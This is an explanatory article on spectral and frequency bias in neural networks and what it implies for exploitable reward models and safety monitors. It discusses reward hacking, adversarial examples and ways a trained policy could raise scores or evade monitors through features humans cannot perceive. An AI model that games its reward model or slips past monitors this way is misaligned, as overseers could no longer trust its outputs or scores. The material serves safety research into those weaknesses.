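# What frequency biases in neural networks imply for exploitable reward models and monitors

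## What are reward models, monitors and frequency bias?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to another AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated picture, to estimate how much people would like it. Developers then train the other system, known as the policy, to produce outputs that score well. A monitor is a learned model that flags inputs, outputs or internal states as unsafe or unwanted. Both stand in for human judgement, and both are usually trained the same way as other neural networks, by gradient descent. This algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers (weights) in small steps until the network fits its examples.

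Neural networks trained by gradient descent learn some patterns more easily than others. Frequency bias is a loose name for the differences that depend on how rapidly a pattern varies. The best known is spectral bias, the tendency to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. These biases would matter for safety if they led reward models and monitors to rely on features that people cannot see. A policy could then learn to produce those features instead of good work, and people checking its output would not notice.

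### Learning a score from comparisons

The data for a reward model usually consists of pairs of answers, because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

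The reward model takes in the prompt x together with an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. They remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and substitute a small one that turns the model's internal summary of the text into a single score. (In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, that summary is a list of 4,096 numbers.) The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

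loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, and the next update raises its score relative to the other answer's. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

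The loss contains no information about why the annotator preferred one answer. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a network can lower the loss on this pair by using any of those properties, or one that no person would think to list. Over many thousands of pairs, accidental properties tend to cancel out, but any property that consistently accompanies the preferred answer remains predictive of the preference, whether or not anyone cares about it.

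### Three ways to optimise against the score

*Reward gradients* are the most direct method. They require the score to be a smooth function of the output, as it is for images. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) applies them to a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, over 50 steps in the paper's experiments. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel of the finished image would raise the score. The same calculation then runs backwards through the generator to show how to change its weights. On one predictor of aesthetic quality, this method reached high scores more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning.

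*Reinforcement learning* needs only the scores themselves, and so it also works for text, where a word cannot change by a small amount. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from sensible language, so developers add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally its own starting point. The policy then maximises

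average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own outputs of log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference), and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference produced some odd phrase once in a thousand answers and the trained policy produces it in every second answer. The logarithm of that ratio is about 6.2, so at τ = 0.1 each use of the phrase loses 0.62 points of reward. The phrase may raise the score by more than that, so the penalty discourages exploitation without ruling it out. Lambert derives the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/τ) and rescales. One extra point of score therefore makes an output about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others at τ = 0.1, and 2.7 times more likely at τ = 1.

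*Best-of-n selection* leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n candidates, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. That candidate wins partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrated it. If all candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed error, the winner's score would be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average with 10 candidates, and by about 2.4 with 75. In experiments on robot controllers, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic predicted scores as the number of candidates grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that the problem is bound to appear once n is large.

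The methods differ in how much they reveal about the reward model. A gradient gives a direction for changing every pixel at once. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n get only one number per output, and can only build on outputs that the policy occasionally produces. They may therefore miss a weakness that a gradient finds in a few steps.

### Monitors

Many chat services run safety classifiers such as Llama Guard or WildGuard to check the main model's prompts and responses. Other monitors examine a model's internal activity. A monitor differs from a reward model mostly in how it is used, since the same network could serve as either.

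A policy gets no training signal from a monitor that only observes it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, subjectively rates the risk that a policy exploits its overseer as high for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, and as low to medium for tools that only audit. The paper adds that even auditing can create some pressure to exploit the monitor. If developers stop a training run whenever the monitor flags a problem, adjust the settings and try again, they are searching for a policy that passes. If they use the monitor's output as a reward or penalty, it becomes part of the training target and is as exposed to exploitation as a reward model. Outside attackers who can query a monitor can also search for inputs it misses, whatever the policy was trained to do.

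### Slow and fast waves

In a year of hourly temperature readings from one town, most of the rise and fall is a single slow wave, warm in summer and cold in winter. Added to it are a faster wave with 365 peaks, one for each afternoon, and still quicker changes from passing clouds and showers. The number of peaks in a given stretch is the wave's frequency. A monthly average removes the daily wave and leaves the yearly one almost unchanged. Any finite record of this kind is exactly a sum of waves, and a standard calculation, the Fourier transform, gives the strength of each.

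Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness changes with position in an image. A broad shadow across a wall has low spatial frequency, while grain that alternates from one pixel to the next has the highest spatial frequency the image can hold. Function frequency is how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. Imagine blending one photograph into another in small steps and plotting the reward model's score at each step. A gentle slope indicates low function frequency, and a jagged line indicates high function frequency. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, and does not directly concern grain in the photograph. Papers on both subjects use the term "high frequency" without specifying which kind they mean, which makes it easy to apply a result about one to the other without justification.

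### Adversarial examples and reward hacking

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that "induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each colour value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The altered copy looks the same to a person, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the classifier labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the copy a gibbon with 99.3%.

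Goodfellow and colleagues explained this without assuming anything unusual about the network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the results. If every number changes by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the total by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. The weakness therefore hardly ever shows up by chance, but a search that follows the gradient finds it immediately.

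The changes that make an input adversarial are often invisible to people, but the definition doesn't require them to be. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) describe the belief that it does as a common misunderstanding, and cite a conspicuous printed patch that makes classifiers report a toaster.

Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things under tables. *DiT-Air* (2025) describes a real case, in which researchers optimised the DiT-Air image generator against HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated pictures. HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images,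 so they stopped training early to limit the damage. The cause of such a case may be a score that changes when nothing of value has changed (an over-sensitivity error) or one that stays the same when something of value has changed (an over-smoothing error).

An adversarial example usually makes a limited change to a given input, whereas a policy can change its output as far as the KL penalty or training time allows. But adversarial examples and reward hacking overlap. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats gradient-based reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack, in which the generator learns to make small changes to an image that greatly raise its score without improving its quality.

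### What "imperceptible" can mean

Writers on this subject speak loosely of features that humans cannot perceive, and they mean at least three different things.

A feature is *undetectable* if a person cannot find it under normal viewing or reading, even when comparing the versions with and without it side by side. The faint pattern on the panda is an example.

A *visible but meaningless* feature is one that people can see but can't interpret. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (fragments of words) because an accident of reward-model training gave those tokens high scores. The unrealistic artefacts described in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fit this category, since anyone can see that something is wrong with the picture.

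A *legible but unnoticed* feature is one that people see and understand without realising that it drives the score. Length is the usual example, because readers can tell a long answer from a short one, but few would guess that the extra paragraphs raised the score.

*Incorporating Hidden Layer representation into Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2020) drew part of this division earlier, separating imperceptible adversarial examples from unrecognisable ones. Only the undetectable kind is imperceptible in the strict sense. The difference matters in practice because inspecting a sample of outputs will expose gibberish, and plotting score against length will expose a length bias, but closer inspection will not reveal a pattern that people cannot see. An exploit can also change kind during training. According to *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), methods that follow the reward gradient often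 raise scores through imperceptible fine-grained artefacts and end in visible damage to texture, which would move a single run from the first kind to the second. The evidence in later sections is sorted by these three kinds because a finding about one may not hold for another.

### The argument under test

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that learned overseers have weaknesses and that a policy trained on their judgments will tend to exploit them. Frequency bias would explain which weaknesses to expect and why people would miss them. The combined argument has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

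1. Neural networks favour certain features: they learn some kinds of function and some kinds of input pattern more readily than others, in ways that theory can predict.
2. Some of the favoured features are imperceptible to people. A bias toward broad, visible patterns would make this premise false even if the first were true.
3. Reward models and monitors inherit this reliance. Most of the theory and many of the experiments concern small networks or image classifiers, so the step to a large language model with a scoring layer needs evidence of its own.
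4. Optimisation exploits these features. A weakness may exist and still go unused, if the policy never produces the feature or if some cruder trick, such as writing more, raises the score sooner.

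## Which functions do neural networks learn first, and why?

Spectral bias, which concerns function frequency, is the best-supported part of the first premise, that networks favour some functions over others in predictable ways.

### Ten sine waves

The clearest demonstration that neural networks learn slow waves before fast ones uses a function with only one input. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) added together ten sine waves that complete 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1, and sampled the sum at 200 evenly spaced points. They then trained a network on those points for 80,000 steps. It had six layers of 256 ReLUs, which are units that output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. Every 100 steps, they used a Fourier transform of the network's output to measure how much of each wave it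 had reproduced. The network learned the slowest waves first and the fastest last, even in a second version where the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest and missing it therefore added 100 times as much squared error.

Fast waves were also more fragile. After training, Rahaman and colleagues shifted all the weights a fixed distance in each of 100 random directions and measured how much of each wave remained. Shifts that had little effect on the slow waves weakened the fast ones considerably. The researchers interpret this to mean that a network can express a fast wave only when many weights fit together precisely, which few settings of the weights achieve.

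A function of one variable is much simpler than a reward model, so the same team also experimented on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 pixels. They trained a network to tell two digits apart after adding an error to the labels that rose and fell in a wave as the overall magnitude of the image increased. When the error varied slowly with magnitude, it did lasting damage because the network fitted it along with the digits. When it varied quickly, it barely affected the best result on clean validation images, because the network fitted the digits first. The validation loss worsened only later, as the network began to fit the noise too.

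Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe the same low-to-high order in *Frequency Principle* and call it by that name. They tested larger networks, including the image classifier VGG16, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A full Fourier transform over hundreds of input dimensions is impractical, so they used two shortcuts. They examined the single direction along which the images vary most, and they averaged each image's label with those of similar images to split the target into a smooth part and a remainder. With both methods, errors in the slowly varying part fell first. Not every iterative method follows this order. On Poisson's equation, a standard problem in physics, the traditional Jacobi method removed rapidly varying errors first, while a neural network removed slowly varying ones first.

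### Why slow errors shrink sooner

The cause can be seen in a single training step. Write f(x) for the network's output at input x, and e(x) for its error there. Let ∇f(x) be the list of how strongly the output at x responds to each weight. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes the weights by −η times the sum of e(x′)∇f(x′) over all training inputs x′, where η is the step size. To a good approximation, the output at any x then changes by

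change in f(x) = −η Σ K(x, x′) e(x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x. It is usually large when the two inputs are similar. If the error oscillates slowly across inputs, neighbouring inputs need corrections in the same direction, so each correction helps the others. If the error oscillates quickly, neighbouring inputs need opposite corrections, which largely cancel.

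To make this exact, treat K as a table with one row and one column for each training input. Certain patterns of error, the eigenvectors of the table, keep their shape during training and only shrink. Each step multiplies the error in pattern i by (1 − ηλᵢ), where λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. After t steps the fraction left is

(1 − ηλᵢ)^t ≈ exp(−ηλᵢt)

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01 and two patterns have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. After 300 steps, 5% of the initial error remains in the first pattern and 97% remains in the second. Reducing the second pattern's error to 5% takes about 30,000 steps. These percentages don't depend on the size of the initial error, which fits the experiment in which the network learned high-frequency waves last even when their amplitudes were large.

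*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) reviews this derivation and its main assumption, that K stays fixed during training. The assumption becomes accurate for extremely wide networks, in which each weight hardly needs to change (the lazy regime). In the feature-learning regime, the weights change more, and K changes as the network learns.

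### How long each frequency takes

Relating eigenvalues to frequencies requires an assumption about the data. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) took inputs spread evenly around a circle. K then depends only on the angle between two inputs, and the error patterns are ordinary sine and cosine waves. For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the eigenvalue of a wave with k cycles falls roughly as 1/k². Learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so it grows roughly as k², and a wave with ten times the frequency takes about 100 times as long to learn. This rule is accurate only for larger k. Their exact formula gives a factor of almost exactly 100 between frequencies 5 and 50, but about 217 between frequencies 1 and 10, because the frequency-1 wave has an unusually large eigenvalue.

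To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. Learning time grew with frequency k as k^1.94 for both a shallow network and one with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a ten-layer residual network, which has shortcut connections between layers. With a classification loss in place of squared error, the exponent was 2.34. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, theory predicts that learning time grows as about k³, and the measured exponents ranged from 2.74 to 3.13. At a rate of k³, a wave of frequency 10 would take around 1,000 times as long to learn as one of frequency 1. The exponent rises further with the dimension of the input.

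These rules describe how learning time grows with frequency, but they can be badly off for a particular run. In another of their demonstrations, a network learned the sum of a wave of frequency 4 and a wave of frequency 14. It fitted the frequency-4 wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole function only after about 22,000. The whole function therefore took about 440 times as long, whereas the k² rule gives a factor of about 12.

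The same paper describes a case in which low frequency doesn't help at all. Most networks include bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's weighted sum. In a shallow ReLU network without them, the eigenvalue of every odd frequency from 3 upward is zero, so the network can learn a wave with four cycles around the circle but not one with three. The eigenvalue determines what a network learns early, and frequency predicts the eigenvalue only under suitable conditions.

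### What remains of the bias after training

Given enough training steps, a large network also fits patterns that vary quickly. Basri and colleagues trained an image classifier on MNIST after changing half the labels at random. Accuracy on clean test images first improved, then declined as the network memorised the wrong labels. A reward model trained for too long could absorb annotators' random mistakes in the same way, so spectral bias protects against such noise only temporarily.

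The bias has a more lasting effect on what the network does between its training examples. In the lazy regime, as Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, explain, gradient descent ends at the function that fits the data with the smallest possible value of

Σ (strength of pattern i)² / λᵢ

If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k² with frequency k, a wave of frequency 10 adds 100 times as much to this sum as an equally strong wave of frequency 1. The network therefore uses high-frequency waves only where the data require them. Ghosh and colleagues exploited this on a physics problem with infinitely many mathematically valid solutions. Small networks recovered the physically correct function to within a few percent from a symmetry condition, the function's behaviour at one end of its range, and its value at a single point.

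That worked because the correct functions in that field turned out to be smooth. A reward model's training comparisons also leave gaps, because they cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a policy could write, but nothing guarantees that human preferences are smooth in those gaps. For example, changing one digit can make a correct calculation wrong. The extreme case is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, note that flipping any single bit reverses the answer, which makes parity the fastest-varying function on bit strings. Xu and colleagues attribute networks' poor generalisation on parity to the frequency principle. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a comparable bias towards functions whose outputs rarely change when a single symbol changes.

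### What strengthens or weakens the bias

Ghosh and colleagues explain that eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency for ReLU networks, and exponentially for smooth units such as tanh and GELU. If the eigenvalues fell as e^(−k), for example, frequency 10 would take about 8,100 times as long to learn as frequency 1, instead of 100 times. Engineers who need a network to reproduce fine detail can feed it sines and cosines of the input, or use units that are sine waves. According to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026), both techniques concentrate the kernel on a band of frequencies that the designer can choose.

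Rahaman and colleagues derived an upper limit on how steep a ReLU network's function can be. The limit depends on the size of the weights, which grow only gradually during training. This offers a second explanation for why networks learn high frequencies late. For a given weight size, the limit rises exponentially with the number of layers and polynomially with their width. The limit therefore allows bigger networks to learn steeper functions, but it doesn't establish that they do.

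How easily a network learns a function depends partly on the shape of the data. Real inputs don't fill the whole input space. Photographs, for example, are a tiny and oddly shaped subset of all possible grids of pixels. Rahaman and colleagues imitated this by placing training points on a flower-shaped curve in a plane and training a network to reproduce waves that ran along the curve. The network learned fast waves more easily when the flower had more petals. On a flower with 20 petals, the distance from the centre rises and falls 20 times in one trip around the curve, so a network can produce a wave of frequency 20 along the data by computing this distance, which varies slowly across the plane. Similarly, a distinction that looks abrupt from one typical answer to the next could be gradual for a reward model, depending on how its internal representation arranges the answers.

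In the flower experiment, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights both classified points on the curve almost perfectly, but gave very different answers elsewhere in the plane. Spectral bias was not enough to determine the networks' outputs away from the data. This is a concern for reward models, because a policy under optimisation can move to outputs unlike any that annotators compared.

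Networks learn faster where training examples are closer together. Basri and colleagues extended their theory to unevenly distributed data in 2020 and found that, partway through training, the learned function contains higher frequencies in dense regions than in sparse ones. On this account, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons about cooking and a handful about tax law should draw finer distinctions between answers about cooking than between answers about tax law.

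The evidence on how the optimiser affects spectral bias is mixed. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) attributes the bias to common optimisers, such as Adam and Muon, using only the loss's slope and not its curvature, and proposes a method that uses curvature to reduce it. But the review by Xu, Zhang and Cai reports the same low-to-high frequency order with L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which estimate curvature, so curvature information doesn't reliably remove the bias. Muon may also differ from other slope-based optimisers. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that it learned the strong and weak components of an imbalanced dataset more evenly than two simpler methods. In matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a deep network, *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) found that the bias depends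 on the stage of training as well as the optimiser, so optimisers can't simply be ranked from most to least biased.

### Measuring the bias in image classifiers

A CIFAR-10 image classifier takes 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), far too many to compute its Fourier transform directly. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) introduced two indirect measurements of its frequency content.

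Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' first method extends the label noise of Rahaman and colleagues to ten classes. They define a wave over the space of images, and its value at each photograph sets how much probability to take from the correct label and share equally among all ten classes. If the wave's value for a picture of a cat is 0.4, the training label becomes 64% cat and 4% each of the other classes. A network that has learned the classes but not the wave does better on the original labels than on the altered ones, and this advantage shrinks once it starts to fit the wave. They repeated the training with waves of different frequencies to compare how readily a network learns each one. Networks fitted sufficiently slow waves almost immediately, but did not fit sufficiently fast ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily.

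The label-noise method requires training every network from scratch, and it changes the training data, whose effect one may want to study. The second method works on networks that are already trained. It blends one test photograph into another in 50 to 100 steps, records the network's class probabilities at each step, and calculates what share of their variation lies above a fixed frequency. For CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used 200 pairs of photographs within each class and 200 pairs for each of the 45 combinations of two different classes. They also tested the method on artificial functions of known frequency, and it gave higher readings for the higher-frequency functions.

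As training went on, the function became smoother along paths between two photographs of the same class and more abrupt along paths between photographs of different classes. A single overall measure of frequency would have missed this difference. The difference was larger in more accurate networks. It also grew with more training data, with better data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), and when the researchers trained a new network on the outputs of an earlier one. Blending the training images too strongly reduced the difference and lowered accuracy.

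On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the pattern was similar but less uniform. The function became more abrupt between classes during training. Within classes it became smoother in some networks, such as ResNets, and slightly more abrupt in others, such as CoAtNets. A ResNet was also less smooth within classes whose photographs varied a lot. Complexity therefore rises in some places while it falls in others, so these classifiers do not simply begin smooth and grow steadily more complex.

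A safety classifier with the same shape would give steady outputs well inside a category and change them abruptly near its edge. It is less clear how a reward model would behave, since it gives a continuous score and has no classes to separate. Even for classifiers, smoothness along these paths is weak evidence of robustness, because the paths run between randomly chosen photographs, while an attacker picks the steepest direction available, as with the altered panda.

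### From frequencies to the structure of the data

Recent theory replaces the question of which frequencies a network learns first with the question of which patterns in its data it learns first. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, start from the directions in which a dataset varies. They approximate the kernel's error patterns by polynomials along those directions, and give each polynomial the eigenvalue

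λ = c × (product of the variances of the directions it uses)

If the polynomial raises a direction to the k-th power, that direction counts k times. The factor c depends on the network and on the polynomial's degree, which is the sum of these powers.

Suppose direction A has variance 1 and direction B has variance 0.01, and c is 1 for degree one and 0.1 for degree two. A linear function of B then has eigenvalue 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, while a quadratic function of A has eigenvalue 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The network learns the more complicated function first because the data vary more along A, so it would be misleading to call this a preference for simple functions.

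Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for normally distributed data in two limiting cases, and found that it predicted eigenvalues well on real image datasets, including ImageNet. Outside the lazy regime, ordinary multilayer networks that were free to change their features still learned the polynomials in the predicted order, although their learning time grew only as 1/√λ. In the example above, such a network would learn the quadratic function about 3 times sooner than the linear one, compared with 10 times sooner under a fixed kernel.

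*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) reaches a compatible view from the theory of very deep networks. It describes spectral bias as a bias toward a dataset's main directions of variation rather than toward low frequencies as such. This fits the earlier finding by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues that CIFAR-10 networks most readily learn functions of the broad patterns that dominate natural images. The optimiser can change which directions a network favours. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) analyses a single unit trained with different rescalings of the gradient. Every version reached the same loss, but some ended up more sensitive to high-variance directions than others. Similarly, two reward models could be equally accurate on held-out comparisons but differ in how sensitive they are to these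 directions.

How far fixed-kernel theory applies to large trained networks is still an open question, with some evidence on both sides. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) tracked the kernel of an image-generating diffusion model as it trained on 256 photographs of faces. The individual eigenvalues shifted but stayed in two separate groups, even as the model went from producing new faces to mostly reproducing its training images. The small eigenvalues appeared to control the memorising. In that case, the theory described a network well outside the lazy regime.

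*Spectral Reach* (2026) found that feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representations during training, affects which patterns the network can learn. Networks that could do this reshaped their kernels and then learned faint patterns that models with frozen representations never learned. The frozen models included linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on another network's internal activity. Some safety monitors are linear probes, and the result suggests that they would learn only the stronger patterns in that activity, while a reward model whose weights all adapt could learn to use much weaker ones.

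## Does a preference for smooth functions keep a network off detail that people cannot see?

A preference for smooth functions does not keep a network from using detail that people cannot see. Spectral bias delays the learning of functions whose output changes rapidly as the input changes, but a function can change slowly and still depend only on pixel-level grain. Networks do tend to learn fine detail late, and a better explanation than spectral bias is that fine detail varies so little in natural images. Low variance delays the learning of a fine feature but does not prevent it, so a network that trains for long enough can come to depend on detail that nobody can see.

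### One word for two quantities

The two kinds of frequency share a name because an image, like a network, is a function. As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains, the image's input is a pixel's location and its output is that pixel's brightness. A reward model's input is instead the whole image. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that reads handwritten digits of 784 pixels. The spatial frequency of a digit has two coordinates, horizontal and vertical, while the frequency of the network's function has 784, one for each pixel's brightness.

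Other papers conflate the frequencies of the function a network learns with spatial frequencies in an image. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021), a paper on image generators, distinguishes the two but then applies the same principle to both, that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. *Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) starts with a network that fits a sum of three sine waves, where the frequencies are those of the function, and then moves to the small filters inside an image classifier, where the frequencies are spatial. Such papers may well be right about images, but spectral bias can't be the reason, because it concerns only the frequencies of the function.

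In an implicit neural representation, a smooth function does mean a smooth picture. This kind of network stores a single picture by taking in a pixel's location and returning its colour. The function it learns is the picture itself, so spectral bias leaves the picture blurred until late in training. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence*, which proposes an optimiser for these networks, describes the high frequencies as lagging by orders of magnitude. This result doesn't carry over to reward models and monitors for images, because they take in the whole picture at once.

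### A smooth score for invisible grain

A smooth function can still depend on detail that people cannot see, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a checkerboard with one square per pixel lies over a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The function's score is the total brightness under the white squares minus the total under the black ones. Brightening every pixel equally leaves the score unchanged, and a broad shadow barely changes it, because neighbouring pixels cancel. Raising every pixel under a white square by 1/255, a single 8-bit step, and lowering every other pixel by the same amount raises the score by about 197, although hardly anyone could see the difference. Random changes of that size would typically move it by about 0.9.

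This score is a weighted sum of pixels, so it is linear. If one image blends steadily into another, the score changes at a constant rate. No function that varies at all is smoother than that, yet this score depends only on the finest pattern the image can contain.

A smooth function can still be steep. Xu and colleagues note that a function with strong high frequencies may react sharply to a small change of input, as with adversarial examples, but a sharp reaction doesn't require high frequencies. Multiplying the checkerboard score by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times steeper without adding oscillation. Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum of this kind to explain the altered panda.

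The opposite combination is possible too. A score can swing rapidly up and down while depending only on something broad, such as average brightness.

| | Depends on a broad pattern | Depends on the finest detail |
|---|---|---|
| Output changes steadily | Average brightness | Overlap with a checkerboard |
| Output swings back and forth | A fast wave in average brightness | A fast wave in checkerboard overlap |

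Spectral bias favours the top row over the bottom row. By itself it gives no preference between the columns.

The theory of learning speeds supports this reading. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the kernel that Basri and colleagues analysed is rotationally symmetric. A rotation can turn average brightness into checkerboard overlap, so a wide, fully connected network would learn the two equally fast. On the same kind of data, *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) found that learning is slower for target polynomials of higher degree, and that networks learned linear functions faster than quadratic ones. If photographs were spread this way, the checkerboard score would be among the first things a network learned.

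### Fine detail is faint in photographs

The power spectrum of photographs, which gives the variance at each spatial frequency f, falls roughly as 1/f². *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes a classic measurement in which Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and found that power fell as 1/f^1.81. When Ruderman turned every pixel pure black or pure white, the exponent changed only to 1.80. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured an exponent close to 2 on another collection of photographs. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) gives about 2 as typical of natural scenes and reports larger values for mammograms, so fine detail is even fainter in them.

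This pattern comes from how objects fill a scene. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and have similar brightness, which jumps only at the edges. Ruderman reproduced the pattern with a model that drops shapes of random size and greyness onto a plane, where later shapes partly cover earlier ones. The mixture of even patches and edges has the same statistics at every zoom level.

Under a 1/f² law, a wave 100 times finer than another has 1/10,000 of its variance and 1/100 of its standard deviation. With Ruderman and Bialek's exponent, it has about 1/4,200 of the variance. An ordinary image 224 pixels wide covers this range, since it can hold waves of 1 to 112 cycles across.

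These figures are for single waves. When frequency doubles, there are four times as many distinct waves, each with a quarter of the variance, so under an exact 1/f² law the total variance in each doubling stays the same. The fine detail in a photograph is therefore not negligible in total, but its variance is spread over a very large number of directions, and the learning speed in each direction depends only on the variance in that direction.

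### A model with two features

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much low variance delays learning and what happens afterwards. Suppose a network predicts a target, such as people's ratings of pictures, as a weighted sum of two independent features. The target and both features have mean zero, and the target has variance 1. The coarse feature has standard deviation σ = 10 and correlation ρ = 0.8 with the target. The fine feature has σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1.

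Because the features are independent, gradient descent on squared error treats each weight separately. Starting from zero, with step size η, each weight after t steps is approximately

w(t) = (ρ/σ) × (1 − e^(−ησ²t))

This is a special case of a formula in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. The variance σ² determines how fast a weight approaches its final value, and the correlation divided by the standard deviation determines that value.

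| Feature | Standard deviation σ | Correlation ρ | Speed σ² | Final weight ρ/σ | Variance explained ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 10 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.08 | 64% |
| Fine | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |

The coarse weight approaches its final value 10,000 times faster than the fine weight. With a step size of 0.001, the coarse weight comes within 5% of its final value after about 30 steps, while the fine weight needs about 300,000. A developer who stops after 1,000 steps gets a model with a fine weight of 0.01, so early stopping has in effect left the fine feature out. The model already explains 64.02% of the target's variance, out of an attainable 65%, so the loss curve looks flat and stopping seems sensible.

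With long training, the network learns to use the fine feature, and gives it a weight 12.5 times that of the coarse feature. This hardly matters on ordinary inputs, because a typical variation in the fine feature moves the prediction by 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the coarse one. The large weight matters only when an optimiser can change the features.

The fine feature can get the larger weight even if it is barely informative. By the same arithmetic, any correlation above 0.008 is enough, and a feature with that correlation explains less than 0.01% of the variance. If the model trains to convergence on only 5,000 examples, even a fine feature with no true relation to the target will typically get a weight of about 0.08, positive or negative, by chance, which is as large as the coarse weight.

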